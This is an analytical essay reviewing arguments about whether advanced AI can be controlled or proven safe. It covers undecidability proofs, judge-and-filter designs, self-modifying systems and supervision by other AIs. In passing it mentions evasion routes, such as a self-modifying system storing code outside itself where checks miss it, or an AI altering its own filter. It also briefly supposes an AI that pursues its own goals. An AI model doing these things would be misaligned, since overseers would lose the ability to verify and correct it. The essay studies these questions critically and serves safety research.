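A commenter on the essay suggested that an aligned AI would shut itself down if it couldn't stay safe, and compared it to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf and kill everyone he loves. A defender of the theory objected that the AI might prefer to pursue other goals. That is a reason to doubt that the AI would be aligned, but not to doubt that an aligned AI would shut down. Shutting down would save the people, but it would not refute Ellen and Landry's conclusion, because the self-sustaining AI would no longer exist.

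### Tracking every effect or limiting a few

Several commenters identify step 5 as the main point of disagreement. Ellen argues that control works only through the few effects a system can measure, model and correct, while selection works through all physical effects.

But a controller doesn't always need to track everything that affects its goal. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules. By the data-rate theorem for steering, the information a controller needs depends on how fast errors grow in the quantity it is meant to stabilise. An AI could similarly monitor the temperature, the oxygen level and the concentration of poisons, and respond when any of them approached a dangerous level, without knowing in advance which of its factories would leak.

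A simple calculation shows why the number of uncontrolled effects doesn't decide the matter. Suppose a harmful kind of part makes up one in a million of all parts, and its numbers grow 1% a year faster than those of the others. If nobody removes any, it makes up half of all parts after nearly 1,400 years. If the AI finds and removes 2% of the harmful parts each year, their numbers change by a factor of

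1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99 per year,

so they shrink relative to the others. Even if new ones keep appearing at a rate of one in a million parts a year, their share levels off at about one in 10,000. The AI never eliminates the errors, but they don't accumulate either.

Ellen's side can reply that the AI would not remove harmful parts that its tests fail to recognise. Ellen also points out that detection takes time, and an effect may spread too far before the AI responds. Another defender cites a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, despite inspections meant to prevent such failures. On this view, every engineering disaster reveals some factor that the designers' model left out.

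This is a strong argument against assuming that anyone could list every danger in advance, but it doesn't show that some unlisted danger must eventually kill everyone. An AI could monitor people's health directly, which would reveal many harms whose causes it hadn't anticipated, and it could keep large safety margins in case it reacted slowly. Such a policy would fail against harm that was both sudden and irreversible. To establish step 5, Ellen and Landry would have to show that such harm is unavoidable.

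The essay compares two physical systems that bear on this. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the motions of its molecules average out. The paths of three bodies orbiting one another can't be predicted far ahead because small errors keep growing. Which comparison fits depends on the quantity in question and on how often the AI can correct it. The essay doesn't prove step 5. When a commenter asked where to find a proof, a defender replied that readers would first have to spend considerable time understanding the premises. The argument therefore describes a way an aligned AI could become dangerous, but it doesn't prove that this is inevitable.

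### Control without a guarantee

Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, though he grants that they can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

He distinguishes four types of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

| Type of control | What the car does |
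|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Drives to a rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet |
| Delegated | Takes the passenger to a gym without being asked, because exercise would do them good |

Yampolskiy argues that if people stay in control, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, but if the AI decides what is best, people are no longer in control. He concludes that no option provides both control and safety.

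The dilemma rules out only the combination of complete obedience and complete protection from bad orders. A car could let its passenger choose any destination and still refuse to drive into a crowd. People would have less than full control of such a car, but it would be safer than one that obeyed every order.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, breaks his other argument, made in an interview, into separate premises. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while modifying itself and facing malicious people. A self-modifying system could also store parts of its code outside itself, where a check of the system would miss them. Nobody would get a second chance after an existential catastrophe.

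The comparison with perpetual motion fails in one respect. Conservation of energy rules out even one perpetual motion machine, while a system with some chance of failure may simply never fail. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the chances of a catastrophe in each year that begins without one, the chance of never having one is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If the yearly risk always stays above some fixed level, however low, this product is zero. It can stay close to 1 if the risk falls fast enough.

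| Yearly risk | No catastrophe in 100 years | No catastrophe in 1,000 years | No catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Always 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% at first, then half as much each year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Nobody has shown that the risk from advanced AI could fall this way. But an argument that the risk is always above zero doesn't prove that permanent safety is impossible. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, sets a better standard for such a proof. It would have to show that no AI could modify itself many times while its aims stayed knowably stable and its total chance of failure stayed low.

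Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never "100% safe", which he considers insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. If his premises hold, safety isn't enforceable, because no policy guarantees it, but it may still be satisfiable and even likely. A 1% chance of extinction is much better than a 50% chance, although he writes that there is no such thing as partial safety from an existential catastrophe.

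He is right that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. He quotes Paul Christiano's opposing view that early failures are weak evidence of impossibility, and that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible. Researchers spent decades looking for a strongly polynomial method for linear programming before OpenAI released one in November 2026. The long search counts against the ten-year estimate, but its eventual success supports Christiano's point about early failures.

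Yampolskiy also quotes a short proof that nobody can keep every advanced AI under control. Someone could take a provably safe program, remove its safety features and distribute the result too widely to recall. This shows that one safe AI doesn't make all others safe, but not that every attempt to prevent the distribution would fail.

### A program that harms people only if another one halts

Computability theory offers a more precise argument. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, show that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people. They base their proof on the halting problem:

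1. Suppose that a program called Harm always answers this question correctly.
2. For any program T and input I, write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation. If T halts, the new program then does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

In this proof, containment means that a control strategy stops a machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The proof rules out a checker that always makes this distinction correctly, but not one that sometimes blocks harmless programs. For example, a checker that blocks every program containing a harmful instruction would always block the program in step 2, even when T never halts and the harmful instruction never runs. A checker that blocks all programs would also be safe, but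 it would be useless.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program, receive input as complex as the state of the world, and carry out at least one harmful action. But people can still prove some properties of a machine with these abilities. Suppose a computer runs any program a user enters and controls a robot arm, while a separate circuit keeps the arm below a certain speed. An engineer could verify the speed limit by checking the circuit, even though nobody could predict everything the computer would calculate.

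They anticipate this kind of reply and reject it. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while problems such as epidemics and climate change require machines without these restrictions. Their objection is serious if a machine can do harm by giving advice, since no speed limit makes advice safe. But it concerns what we lose by restricting a machine, and the theorem doesn't show how much we must lose.

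They also cite Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or none. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) counters that the theorem doesn't in general apply to traits such as being contained or moral, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine has them isn't necessarily impossible. One difficulty with applying the theorem is that harm depends on more than what a program computes. The same program may be harmless when it controls a printer and deadly when it controls a crane.

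One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows how much people can establish without a general method. A *busy beaver* is a very simple program that writes at least as many symbols before halting as any other halting program of its size. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states still seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases of that size.

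### Building safe programs instead of testing all of them

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AI systems from components that have been proved safe, using only operations that preserve safety. Repeating these operations gives an unlimited number of provably aligned systems.

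Their simplest design adds a filter to an AI that always halts. A second program, the judge, checks each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless default that the judge accepts. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might produce 1.3, which isn't a valid probability. A filter that changes numbers above 1 to 1 and negative numbers to 0 keeps every output between 0 and 1 without anyone having to understand the network.

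Checking the network on every possible input would also work in principle, but even 100-bit inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, far too many to check. The filter avoids this problem because it checks only the outputs the network actually produces.

The AI has to halt because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. A language model that produces one answer can stop after a fixed number of steps, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a limit on the whole process, or a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward.

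Melo and colleagues acknowledge that being able to decide whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned. It is also hard to define a judge that captures human values. Checking that a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy, but judging whether an instruction to a factory will harm someone requires knowledge of the world. If the judge lacks that knowledge, the proof guarantees only that the judge approved the instruction. Their reply therefore refutes the claim that undecidability rules out every provably aligned AI, but leaves open whether anyone can write a good enough judge.

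### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, agrees that a program can check one fixed, finite system, although the check may take far too long. He objects to Melo and colleagues that the result of the check need not hold for whatever the system turns into.

He considers a rule that turns each program into its next version, and assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some further conditions, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. From this he concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. If so, a system could be certified as permanently safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing.

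This conclusion doesn't follow. In his own example, a program counts as "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification produces a program that answers at most one input. Anyone can therefore predict that the next version will be unsafe, although no program can always decide whether the current version is safe.

Other rules for self-modification make a program's future behaviour unpredictable. Suppose the next version searches the current version's endless series of answers for a zero, and answers only if it finds one. A method that could always predict whether it will answer would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. But designers can choose a rule that keeps behaviour within limits. If version n of a program always outputs 1/n, its output keeps changing but always stays between 0 and 1. A filter would give a self-modifying AI the same kind of guarantee,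 as long as the AI really couldn't alter the filter.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by another AI doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to understand the first AI would need a supervisor too. This is a good objection if the supervisor has to predict the AI's behaviour unaided. But if the AI must provide a proof that each change is safe, a much simpler program can check the proof. Some safe changes would have no proof, and the AI would have to forgo them. Gumbau Mezquita grants that his results don't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

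Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, also argue from undecidability that perfect alignment and full control are unattainable. They propose using many AI agents with different aims, so that no single one dominates. They ran ten debates among language models on ethical questions, with some participants instructed to provoke the others. Openly available models changed their opinions more often and expressed a wider range of views than proprietary ones. The debates tested how easily models influence one another's opinions, but not whether a group of diverse agents could stop a dangerous one from acting.
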